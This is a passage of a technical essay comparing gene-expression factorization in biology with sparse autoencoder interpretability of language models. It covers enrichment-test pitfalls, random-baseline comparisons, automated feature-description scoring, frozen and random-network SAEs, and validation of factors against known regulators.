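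Goeman and Bühlmann explain that the test treats the genes as the sample. Its p-value describes repeating the study with new genes in the same patients, whereas a real replication would measure the same genes in new patients. They recommend shuffling the patients' labels, such as tumour and normal, and recalculating everything, because this preserves the correlations between genes. This can't be applied directly to a factor, which has no patient labels. They add that similar problems affect enrichment tests on clusters of genes. Factors should be at least as vulnerable, because a factorization looks for genes that vary together. A significant overlap may therefore show only that the pathway's genes are correlated in this dataset, which could have a technical cause such as GC content.

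The p-value also depends on which genes could have made the list. If only 10,000 of the 20,000 genes are active in the tissue, and all 200 pathway genes are among them, the expected overlap is 2 instead of 1. The chance of 8 or more is then about 9 in 10,000, more than a hundred times as high as before. A liver factor could match a liver pathway just because both consist of genes active in the liver.

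Databases of gene functions are also uneven. Genes that biologists have studied for decades appear in many gene sets, while obscure genes appear in few or none. A factor with many well-studied genes therefore has many chances to match a set. In *Progress and challenges in the computational prediction of gene function using networks*, Pavlidis and Gillis (2013) consider it part of their field's problem that researchers treat the Gene Ontology, a widely used database of this kind, as a gold standard. The unevenness makes discovery harder, because a factor that matches a known set very well probably reflects something biologists already knew, while a factor for an unknown process may match nothing.

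Very small gene sets can even give absurd results. Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, looked up a cluster of 16 interacting proteins, most of which help the cell mark other proteins for destruction. The most significant match in the Gene Ontology was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because three of the five genes with that label were in the cluster. With 20,000 genes, the probability of an overlap of three by chance is about 4 in a billion, so correcting for multiple tests would not remove the match.

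### Plausible stories about random genes

After an enrichment test, biologists usually search the literature to see whether the genes make sense together. In *A Critical Assessment of Storytelling*, Pavlidis and colleagues (2012) tested how much such a search proves. They simulated 100 datasets of fruit-fly X chromosomes from a population that evolved without natural selection, then ran a standard program for detecting genes recently favoured by selection. The program picked out an average of 43 genes per dataset, all of them false positives.

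Enrichment tests found at least one significant category in 77 of the 100 datasets. Part of the problem was the correction for multiple tests, since even random lists of 50 genes had a significant category 34% of the time. The way such programs pick genes can add to the problem. For example, a long gene is more likely to be picked by chance, so a category with many long genes can look enriched.

Pavlidis and colleagues then pretended that the first dataset was real and searched the literature on its three highest-scoring genes. One responds to light and starvation, and the flies that colonized Europe from Africa met different daylight and habitats. Another gene's protein interacts with the products of two genes that earlier studies had found to be under selection. The third is involved in the immune response. A reviewer might well have accepted all three explanations, although the genes'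 high scores were noise.

A good story supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be harder to find if the hypothesis were false. In terms of odds,

odds after the story = odds before × P(story | real) / P(story | not real)

Suppose a biologist can find a plausible story for 95% of real factors and 90% of meaningless ones. If a factor is equally likely to be real or meaningless, finding a story raises the odds that it is real from 1 to 1 to only about 1.06 to 1. The study looked at genome scans, not factorizations, but a biologist interpreting a factor's top genes has the same literature to draw on and the same freedom to find a story in it. Someone looking for a common theme in 20 passages has that freedom too.

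### Testing a factor on the data that produced it

Biologists often estimate a factor's activities, or group cells into clusters, and then use the same data to test which genes are associated with the factor or clusters. Neufeld, Gao and colleagues (2022) call this double dipping in *Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data*. They simulated 500 cells with five genes, drawing every count from the same distribution with an average of 5, so there were no cell types to find. They then used an algorithm to divide the cells into two clusters and tested whether each gene differed between them. All five p-values were small because the algorithm had separated the cells based on differences in those same counts.

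The practice is common. The tutorials for Seurat and Monocle3, two popular packages for single-cell data, use the same data for both steps. According to *ClusterDE*, Seurat includes a warning about its p-values for this reason.

Setting aside half of the cells for the test doesn't help. To test a gene in those cells, a biologist has to calculate the factor's activity in each of them from the same counts used in the test. If a gene's count in one cell is high by chance, the cell's calculated activity rises too, so the two are correlated even if the factor is meaningless. Splitting the genes avoids this, but then the biologist has to test each half of the genes against a different estimate of the factor.

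Neufeld and colleagues propose a solution called count splitting, which divides the counts themselves. In the simplest version, a coin flip assigns each RNA molecule the sequencer counted to either a training table or a test table. A count of 12 might become 7 in one table and 5 in the other. Both tables contain every cell and every gene. The biologist estimates the activities from the training table, then tests each gene's association with them in the test table.

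This works if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. For a count with mean μ, assigning each molecule to the training table with probability ε gives two independent Poisson counts with means εμ and (1 − ε)μ. A real difference between cells then appears in both tables, but a chance excess in one doesn't affect the other. Each step has less data, so with an even split, the variance of the estimated association roughly doubles.

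If the counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, the two halves are not independent. With an even split, their correlation is r/(r + 2), where r is the extra variance divided by the Poisson variance, so the correlation is 1/3 when the two variances are equal. In the real dataset that Neufeld and colleagues analysed, r was mostly below 1. Statisticians have since developed a version of the splitting method for counts with extra variance.

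That dataset followed stem cells as they developed into heart muscle. Across 10,000 cells from all stages, double dipping and count splitting mostly agreed on which genes changed, since the development was real. The researchers then estimated a path of development using only the 2,303 cells from day 0, before development had begun. Double dipping gave far too many small p-values, while count splitting gave about as many as expected by chance.

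However, count splitting can't detect artefacts. Both halves of a count come from the same cell in the same batch, so a batch effect would appear in both.

SAE researchers can't split activations this way, because activations aren't counts, but they have less need to. They can use a feature's description to predict which text will activate the feature, then test that prediction on passages they didn't use to write the description.

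### How a language model describes a feature

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) outlines the standard procedure for automated interpretation, which Bills and colleagues introduced for neurons in 2023. One language model describes a feature from passages that activate it, and a second uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new passages.

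Researchers score the predictions in several ways, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives the instructions for three of them. In simulation, the second model predicts how active the feature is on a scale from 0 to 10. In detection, it decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. Detection and fuzzing scores measure how often the model ranks a true example above a false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the procedure, so comparing scores from different papers is risky.

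Automatically generated descriptions of language model features contain information, but a typical one scores only about halfway between guessing and perfect prediction. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports median scores of 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 for random descriptions.

One reason may be that researchers often describe a feature from the passages where it is most active. A feature that is active on 0.1% of tokens fires about 2,000 times in 2 million tokens, so a language model given 15 examples to describe gets less than 1% of them. If these are the strongest, the description may not fit the rest. Biologists take the same risk when they name a factor after its top 100 genes and ignore the other 19,900 weights. Including some weaker examples helps, and a third of the examples Tian and colleagues used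 were not simply the strongest.

### Scores that reward broad descriptions

Suppose a feature is active only on contracts, which make up 0.1% of all passages, and a language model describes it as "legal text", which makes up 1%. Half the passages in a detection test might be contracts, and the other half random passages that don't activate the feature. A scorer that looks for legal text would accept all the contracts and reject about 99% of the random passages, so it would be right more than 99% of the time. But in ordinary text, nine out of ten passages that fit the description wouldn't activate the feature.

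The enrichment test penalizes broad names better than tests of feature descriptions do. A gene set with 2,000 members would be expected to share 10 of the top 100 genes by chance, so an overlap of 8 would not support the name. Researchers could penalize broad feature descriptions in a similar way by testing them on harder negative examples, such as legal texts on which the feature is inactive.

A broad description is also a problem when several features share it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) finds that in the largest public collection of feature labels by human experts, 82.1% of the features have a description that also applies to another feature. It proves that a score based on only one feature's activity can't detect this, and proposes scoring descriptions by how well they tell features apart. A shared description isn't necessarily wrong, because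 feature splitting can produce features so similar that no short phrase would separate them.

A prediction rule can even score well without using the descriptions. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined an OpenAI benchmark that lists each neuron's strongest passages first. A rule that predicts activity in the first five passages had a correlation of 0.227 with the true activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4 using the descriptions. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score, but the rule contains no information about any individual neuron.

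Chen then cut passages from natural text at random points, so that position carried almost no information. On these passages, another scoring model reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the right descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. So the descriptions were informative, but the original benchmark measured this poorly. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score that a rule can get without the description, which seems an easy and sensible precaution.

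### Features that miss cases

A description written from passages that activate a feature doesn't show where the feature is inactive, as with the "starts with S" feature that was inactive on "short". To measure this, Tian and colleagues show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and have it write ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that also activate the feature its sensitivity.

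The researchers deliberately leave out the feature's description when producing new passages, because if a feature fails to activate on text that fits its description, the problem could be with either the feature or the description. In early experiments, adding an automatically generated description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, which the researchers think was because some descriptions were too general.

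They applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma-2-2B. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, including 23 that were active on at most a fifth. Overall, sensitivity had a correlation of only 0.24 with the interpretability score.

The new passages seem to have been fair tests. Human judges, who didn't know where each passage came from, looked at 62 new passages that had failed to activate their feature. They rated 79% of these as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples.

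Only 6% of the high-scoring features had low sensitivity, but the test excluded the features most likely to have it. The researchers dropped rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These two filters removed 79% of the features across the SAEs of this width. A feature with low sensitivity may respond unreliably to the concept that people see in its examples, or it may respond reliably to a narrower concept that neither people nor the language model identified. The obvious name would be too broad in either case.

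Average sensitivity was lower in wider SAEs, at 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. Absorption is a likely cause, but sensitivity also fell with width in Matryoshka SAEs, which have much less absorption, so there may be other causes.

### Language models that name gene sets

Hu and colleagues combined the two practices by having language models name lists of genes. Each of five models received a list and returned a name, a short essay supporting it, and a confidence score from 0 to 1, where 0 meant that the model declined to name the list. For gene sets from the Gene Ontology, GPT-4 gave a name close to the official one in 60% of cases and a broader version of the official name in another 13%. The Gene Ontology is public, so GPT-4 may have learned some of these answers in training.

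The controls, in which the researchers replaced half or all of the genes in each set with random ones, are more informative. GPT-4 declined to name 87% of the fully random lists. An ordinary enrichment test found a significant category for 27% of them, when a correction at the 5% level should have allowed only about 5%. The random lists in the fruit-fly study, which went through the same software, g:Profiler, also had too many significant categories. Other language models were often confident about random lists, and Llama 2 was almost as confident about random genes as about real ones. Yet GPT-3.5 had named the real sets about as well as GPT-4, so a model that names real sets well won't necessarily recognize a meaningless one.

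When half of the genes in each list were replaced, enrichment still found a significant match almost every time, while GPT-4 expressed less confidence. Hu and colleagues count this in GPT-4's favour, but the enrichment matches were correct, because half of the genes in each list did share a function. The only mistake would be to apply that function's name to the whole list.

The researchers also tried 300 clusters of genes and proteins from real experiments. They named 229 of them using enrichment and 135 using GPT-4. They then measured the overlap between each named cluster and all the genes associated with its name, as the number of genes in both divided by the number in either. When they required an overlap of at least 10%, only 33 of the enrichment names and 42 of the GPT-4 names were left. The earlier example, in which a list of 100 genes shared 8 with a pathway of 200, would have failed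 too, because its overlap is under 3%.

Human experts checked 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays and could fully verify 88% of them. But true sentences can still add up to a misleading story. GPT-4 named the cluster of 16 proteins after complexes that mark proteins for destruction, and the study counts all 16 as supporting that name. Yet GPT-4 wrote in its essay that four of them do not directly interact with these complexes, and connected them through a "potential indirect link".

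All five models are now old, and newer ones may do much better. GeneAgent, which the NIH announced in 2025, checks its analysis of a gene set against curated databases. This should catch factual errors, but it also brings back the databases' bias towards well-studied genes.

Interpretability researchers could use the same control on a language model that describes features. They would give the model passages from many unrelated features, as if they all belonged to one, and record how often it describes a shared theme anyway. This would test the model that writes the descriptions, whereas the current common practice of scoring random descriptions tests only the model that does the scoring.

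## Would random factors score as well?

Researchers can check other scores the way they checked GPT-4's names for gene lists, by calculating them for random factors. A real factor's score is evidence only to the extent that it beats this null baseline. Random factors have scored surprisingly well, both in cancer research and with SAEs.

### Random genes that predict survival

A signature is a list of genes whose combined activity is supposed to indicate something about a tumour. Many cancer studies identified genes that respond to some mechanism in mice or cultured cells, showed that these genes predict how long patients survive, and concluded that the mechanism matters in human cancer. In *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011) tested the last step on 295 breast cancer patients from the Netherlands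 Cancer Institute. For each signature, they calculated the first principal component of its genes, split the patients at the median and compared survival in the two halves.

The researchers began with three signatures that have no obvious connection to cancer: the effect of laughter after a meal on blood cells, the location of skin cells on the body, and the effect of social defeat on the brains of mice. All three predicted survival. So did 67% of 1,890 gene sets from a public database, at a threshold of p < 0.05. When they replaced each of these sets with the same number of random genes, 77% of the random sets predicted survival.

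They then compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. By the ordinary test, 42 of the 47 predicted survival. But 11 did worse than the median random set, and only 18 beat at least 95% of the random sets.

This counts against many of the individual signatures, but not against the group as a whole. If the 47 were no better than random genes, we would expect about two to beat 95% of the random sets and 23 or 24 to fall below the median. The published signatures did better than that, so they are better than random on average. Some of this advantage may arise because researchers built some of the signatures from genes that correlate with survival or cell division.

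### A signal in more than half of the genes

Random genes predict survival because so many genes are correlated with proliferation, or cell division, which doctors have long used to predict the course of breast cancer. To measure proliferation, Venet and colleagues started from PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA. Their index was the median level of the 131 genes most positively correlated with PCNA across 36 healthy tissues. Among the breast cancer patients, 58% of all genes were significantly correlated with this index.

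Many genes that each correlate weakly with proliferation can together measure it very well. Suppose each gene has a correlation of 0.2 with proliferation, positive or negative, and the genes are otherwise independent. If we flip the signs of the negative ones and take an average, 10 genes give a correlation of 0.54 and 100 genes give 0.90. The first principal component of a large signature is similar to such an average. This fits Venet and colleagues' finding that 26% of single genes predicted survival, compared with more than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes.

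The researchers then removed the part of each gene's level that a straight-line fit to the index could predict. Most of the published signatures lost most of their ability to predict survival, though a few remained strong predictors. When the researchers shuffled the index among patients and repeated the adjustment, the signatures predicted survival as well as before, so the loss was not just a side effect of adjusting the data.

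Removing known cell-cycle genes from a signature doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining genes still carry the proliferation signal. The genes left in a stem cell signature after this removal were still far more correlated with proliferation than genes in general.

Venet and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. The signatures can still be useful to doctors, who need accurate predictions whether or not a signature's name is right.

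### Direction, cohorts and a different null

Liu, Egan and Zacksenhaus (2013), in *A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, object that the test ignored direction. A biological hypothesis predicts whether high activity makes survival better or worse, but the test accepted either result. They estimate that requiring the predicted direction would halve the number of successful random sets, and halve it again for signatures in which some genes should go up and others down. Both halvings together would reduce the 77% to about 19%. But they would also reduce the 5% expected for genes unrelated to survival to just over 1%, so random sets would still succeed about 15 times as often as expected.

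They also object that the three unrelated signatures were tested on only one group of patients. When they tried the mouse signature on other patients, it had almost no predictive power. However, these patients all had HER2-positive tumours, about half of which lack the oestrogen receptor, and Venet and colleagues note that proliferation predicts survival mainly in tumours with this receptor. The failure is therefore roughly what we would expect if their explanation is right. Venet and colleagues had also repeated their main comparison on a second group of nearly 400 patients, and with relapse instead of death as the outcome. In each of these tests, at most 40% of the 47 signatures beat 95% of random sets.

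In other cancers, adding more cohorts can still make the test much harder. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a test of over 5 million random signatures. Only 1,138 predicted the outcome in each of three cohorts, and none of these predicted it in a fourth after correction for multiple tests.

Liu and colleagues also tested their own signature of 17 genes, which they had derived from mouse cells that can start new tumours. Compared with 1,000 random signatures, it ranked 2nd, 12th and 2nd in three groups of HER2-positive patients. This is a strong result, but it doesn't confirm that the signature measures a property of tumour-starting cells. Several of the genes are immune genes, which Liu and colleagues think were included because immune cells had contaminated the comparison cells. They believe this contamination made the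 signature better at predicting survival.

*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (Saberi Ansar, Eslahchii and colleagues, 2019) tested 48 published signatures against a different null, keeping each signature's genes but shuffling the outcomes among the patients. All but 8 passed. But shuffling the outcomes also breaks the link between proliferation and survival, so a signature can pass just by tracking proliferation. The test shows whether a signature predicts survival at all, which was hardly in dispute. To support a claim about a particular mechanism, a signature has to predict survival better than genes not chosen for that mechanism.

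### Recovering known features

Korznikov and colleagues ran similar checks on SAEs. They first made artificial data, using 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the true features. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of these, with varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on the samples, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active ones.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the true features.

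In a more realistic version, the most common features were active in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, and almost all the features those three recovered were very common.

An SAE can explain so much variance with so few correct features because common features dominate the data. With these frequencies, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. Explained variance also didn't distinguish TopK from the other designs, although TopK had found about five times as many features.

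The test is harsh in one way, because it has only five coordinates for each active feature, compared with about 14 in the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, so the features interfere with one another more. But TopK's near-perfect result shows that an SAE can find the features, at least when they are equally common. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

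### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that had one part kept at or near random values. In the frozen-decoder SAE, the dictionary consists of random vectors and only the encoder is trained. In the soft-frozen version, the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the frozen-encoder SAE, the encoder's weights are random, and only the thresholds and the decoder are trained.

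For BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the best frozen version scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. It scored 0.69 compared with 0.72 on probing, which measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on causal editing. The editing test replaces some feature activities for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score averages how well this changes the intended fact, such as the country, and how well it preserves other facts, such as the language people speak there.

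However, the best frozen version wasn't the same one each time:

| BatchTopK SAE, 160 active features | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No frozen version matches the trained SAE on every measure. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds per SAE, the remaining comparisons don't show that the scores are equal.

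The editing scores from the other two layers are weak evidence either way, because all the SAEs scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, since it would fail to change the intended fact but preserve all the others. One frozen SAE for Llama had an explained variance of zero and did no better than guessing on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE.

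### How random are the frozen SAEs?

The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A decoder vector d with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting vector r has the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u can be any direction at right angles to r. The SAE can therefore learn u freely and point it at a real feature. This gives d a similarity of about 0.6 to that feature, compared with about 0.02 for a typical pair of random vectors in 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given true feature has a chance of less than 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the allowed range of any starting vector. That is correct, but a decoder vector may not need to match a feature so closely to be useful.

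They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which shrinks the learned part from 0.6 to 0.31. The probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. So the objection explains some of the soft-frozen SAE's success, but an SAE doesn't need accurate directions to score well on these tests.

Both versions with a restricted decoder also have a fully trained encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend on those activations, not on the decoder vectors. The frozen encoder is therefore a better test of random features, and it did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

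Comparing SAEs across seeds might separate soft-frozen SAEs from trained ones more clearly. If decoder vectors in two soft-frozen SAEs start in unrelated directions and turn as far as they can towards the same feature, their similarity will be only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Song and colleagues found an average of 0.79 for trained TopK SAEs on the same model, so those SAEs must have learned much more of their directions from the data.

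Frozen TopK SAEs also scored nearly as well as trained ones on Gemma. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. But that conclusion doesn't follow if, as they argue, the scores can't show whether an SAE has found the true features.

### Features from untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. Some copies kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each input token), while others had random embeddings too. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

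A language model described 100 features from each SAE and was scored on how well it identified where they were active. In the largest Pythia model, features from the trained and random networks had similar scores, while the noise control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in small models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

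The features themselves were quite different. One feature from a random network was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. A feature from the trained network was active on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. A random network can produce the first kind because it still gives each token a consistent vector. If the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

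Wx = (WD)z

so the activities z are unchanged and only the dictionary is different. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in the researchers' simulations, passing data through a small random network preserved this sparse structure or even strengthened it.

Heap and colleagues measured the difference by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens, which is low when a feature responds to only one or a few tokens. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks. In the random networks, it was mostly lower and didn't rise in the same way. Some features of the trained network had both high entropy and good descriptions, which suggests they represented something more abstract than a word. The average interpretability score didn't reflect this difference because a feature that detects one word is very easy to describe.

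### Are the factors meaningless or the scores blunt?

Each baseline randomizes something different, so beating it supports a different conclusion.

| Baseline | What stays the same | What is random | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random genes | Patients, outcomes and number of genes | Which genes are in the signature | These genes predict better than arbitrary ones |
| Random dictionary | Network, text and number of features | Decoder or encoder directions | Learning those directions improves the score |
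| Random network | Text, architecture and SAE training | The network's weights | The score depends on what the network learned |

If random factors score as well as real ones, the score isn't evidence that the real ones are meaningful, though they may still be. A signature for low oxygen could measure oxygen accurately and still predict survival no better than random genes, because the random genes measure proliferation. Similarly, a random network's features do detect words. In both cases the baseline contains real information, but not the kind researchers wanted to demonstrate.

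Researchers can check whether a score separates good factors from bad ones by testing it on factors whose quality they already know. Heap and colleagues trained deliberately poor SAEs on Pythia-1B, with only twice as many features as coordinates and four features active per token. These SAEs explained clearly less variance than their normal ones but got about the same interpretability scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests, partly with artificial data whose features were known. Two of the SAEBench measures failed several checks, and the others were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

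Other scores do separate trained SAEs from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained SAEs for a vision model with an untrained SAE and with random activations. Scores based on matching features to labelled concepts dropped sharply for both, while a popular measure of whether features have a single meaning hardly changed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) selected features from SAEs for two Pythia models using one part of the text and tested them on another. About 46% of the features passed, compared with 7% of random controls that were active equally often. Gerasimov and colleagues also found far fewer stable features in a GPT-2 with random weights.

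The SAE results therefore look mostly like a failure of the scores, which is still a serious problem for earlier work that relied on them. The breast cancer results are different. Survival is a good measure of whether a signature helps doctors, and the mistake was to treat a signature's association with survival as evidence for a mechanism.

### Reporting a score as a percentile

A score is easier to judge if researchers report where it falls among the scores of random factors. If b of N random factors score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

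p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

and the percentile is the share of random factors that score lower. The signature that Liu and colleagues ranked 2nd against 1,000 random ones is at about the 99.9th percentile, with p = 0.002. The mouse signature's best rank was 124th, which puts it at about the 88th percentile, with p = 0.12.

The random factors have to resemble the real one in everything except the property being tested. For a signature, this includes size and predicted direction. *Expression Profiling of Mitochondrial Voltage-Dependent Anion Channel-1 Associated Genes Predicts Recurrence-Free Survival* compares a signature with 1,000 random ones of the same size, using a score that keeps the direction of the effect. The p-values were 0.038 for breast cancer, 0.035 for colon cancer and 0.001 for lung cancer. For SAE features, researchers should at least match how often the real feature is active.

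The random factors should also go through the same selection as the real one. If a researcher picks the best of 73,728 features, that feature should be compared with the best of 73,728 random ones. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) applies this idea to the feature whose average activity differed most between two groups of text. The difference was 31.55. Across 200 shuffles of the group labels, the largest difference for any feature averaged 1.43 and never reached 31.55. This rules out a lucky pick, but like shuffling patients' outcomes, it doesn't show that a random dictionary would do worse.

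Computing a percentile for a whole SAE takes a lot of compute, because each baseline is another SAE to train. With three frozen SAEs as the baseline, the lowest possible p-value is 1/4, and a p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 frozen SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues more modestly recommend training all three frozen versions alongside any new design, using several seeds where possible, and reporting the gap for each score separately.

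Percentiles for individual features take much less compute, because a single frozen SAE provides thousands of random features. About 30% of the frozen-encoder features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, so a trained feature with a score of 0.7 is only at about the 70th percentile. Researchers should report the raw scores too, because a percentile doesn't show the size of the gap. If every frozen SAE scored between 0.868 and 0.872, a trained one that scored 0.875 would rank above them all but be hardly any better.

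## Do factors match known causes and survive intervention?

A factor can beat every random baseline and still not correspond to anything that acts as a unit in the cell. Factorization relies on correlations, and genes can be correlated because one protein switches them all on or because one of them switches on the others. They can also be correlated because the samples contain different amounts of a cell type in which they are all active, as was probably the case with neurons in the brain tumours.

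Suppose genes A and B always have the same level. If A switches on B, then silencing A lowers B, but silencing B doesn't change A. If a third gene controls both, silencing A or B leaves the other unchanged. Both arrangements can produce the same table X, so we can't tell them apart by factorizing X.

Activations raise the same problem. A feature may be active on every legal text even though no later layer uses it, for example because it occurs alongside another feature that later layers do use. To find out whether a factor has a causal role, researchers have to intervene and measure the effect, or compare the factor with causes known from earlier experiments.

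### Forty-two methods and the known regulators

Cells control their genes largely through regulators, proteins that bind to DNA and switch nearby genes on or off. (Biologists call them transcription factors, using "factor" in a different sense from the one used here.) For some organisms, databases list which regulator controls which genes.

Saelens, Cannoodt and Saeys (2018), in *A comprehensive evaluation of module detection methods for gene expression data*, used such lists to compare 42 methods for grouping genes into modules. They ran the methods on nine datasets from *E. coli*, yeast, humans and simulations. The known modules included sets of genes that share a regulator, and each method's score was its improvement over randomly permuted known modules. They tuned each method on one dataset and scored it on another, so a method couldn't score well just by fitting the peculiarities of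 one dataset.

Variants of ICA did best overall, but ICA needed many samples, and ordinary clustering did better on small datasets. PCA came last among the five factorization methods. The comparison didn't include NMF.

On the human data, all the methods scored about the same as random modules or worse. Saelens and colleagues blamed false positives in the reference network, where many links were inferred from short DNA patterns that regulators tend to bind. They switched to a score that measures how well the modules cover each regulator's targets. Their explanation is plausible, but changing the score after a bad result makes the human comparison less convincing than the others. If it is right, a method can fail this kind of test because the list of known causes is wrong.

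### Bacterial modules that predicted binding sites

The list for *E. coli* is much better, with over 7,000 regulatory links from experiments. Sastry, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *The Escherichia coli transcriptome mostly consists of independently regulated modules*, ran ICA on 278 expression profiles from a single laboratory. Of the 92 resulting modules, 61 overlapped significantly with the known targets of at least one regulator. Another 15 reflected genetic changes such as a deleted gene, 10 had a shared function but no known regulator, and 6 remained unexplained. *Machine learning uncovers independently regulated modules in the Bacillus subtilis transcriptome* applied a similar analysis to another bacterium and matched 63 of 83 modules to a known regulator.

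On average, 78% of the genes in a matched *E. coli* module were known targets of its regulator. The other 22% could be mistakes in the modules or gaps in the database. Sastry and colleagues checked this for two regulators, MetJ and CysB, by mapping where each binds to DNA. The database listed about 11 of the 17 genes in the MetJ module as targets, but the experiment found MetJ binding sites next to all 17. All but one of the genes in CysB's two modules had a CysB binding site. Of the 11 listed targets that ICA had left out of these regulators' modules, 9 had no detectable binding site nearby. The factorization had therefore corrected both omissions and errors in the database. Binding doesn't prove that a regulator changes a gene's activity, but ICA had no information about binding, so these results strongly support the modules.

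The researchers also grew the bacteria in ten new media, chosen to activate 20 regulators, and 15 of the 20 responded as predicted. Seven of the media were meant to activate two regulators at once, and for two of them ICA merged the pair into one module. This could happen only if ICA was run on data that included the new samples, so the test was not fully independent.

Two modules overlapped strongly with the known targets of PurR, which represses genes for making the building blocks of DNA and RNA. One module consisted mostly of genes for making purines and the other of genes for making pyrimidines. When the researchers deleted the gene for PurR, the purine genes became more active, but the activity of the pyrimidine module did not change, so something else probably controls most of the variation in that module. If the researchers had relied on an enrichment test alone, they would have named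 both modules after PurR, which would have been misleading for the pyrimidine module.

These data are unusually informative because they contain interventions. One study deleted ten poorly understood regulators, and its samples produced five new modules. Two consisted mainly of a single deleted gene, and the other three consisted of the targets of a deleted regulator. A collection of tumour biopsies contains no such experiments, so ICA can use only natural variation. *The transcriptional regulatory network of the Escherichia coli MG1655 reference strain* reports that including data from altered strains changes which genes belong to a module.

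### What gene silencing can show

In human cells, biologists can turn a gene down with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which blocks the gene without cutting the DNA. Combined with single-cell sequencing, it lets them silence many genes in one experiment and measure how silencing each one affects the factors. In 2024, Schnitzler and colleagues silenced genes to test factors found in blood-vessel cells.

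If silencing a gene lowers a factor's activity, the gene affects at least part of the factor, but the factor may not be a unit. Suppose a factor has weights of 4, 2 and 1 on three genes. If silencing a regulator lowers the three genes by 2, 1 and 0.5, in proportion to their weights, the least-squares estimate of the factor's activity falls by 0.5. If only the first gene falls by 2 and the others don't change, the estimate still falls by 8/21, or about 0.38. The two drops are similar, although in the second case the regulator controls just one of the three genes. To support the factor as a whole, biologists have to check that its genes change together, roughly in proportion to their weights.

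### Ablation and steering

SAE researchers can change the factor itself. In symbols, ablating feature f turns the activation vector x into

x − z_f d_f

To steer with the feature, they add its decoder vector with a chosen strength α, as *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes:

x + α d_f

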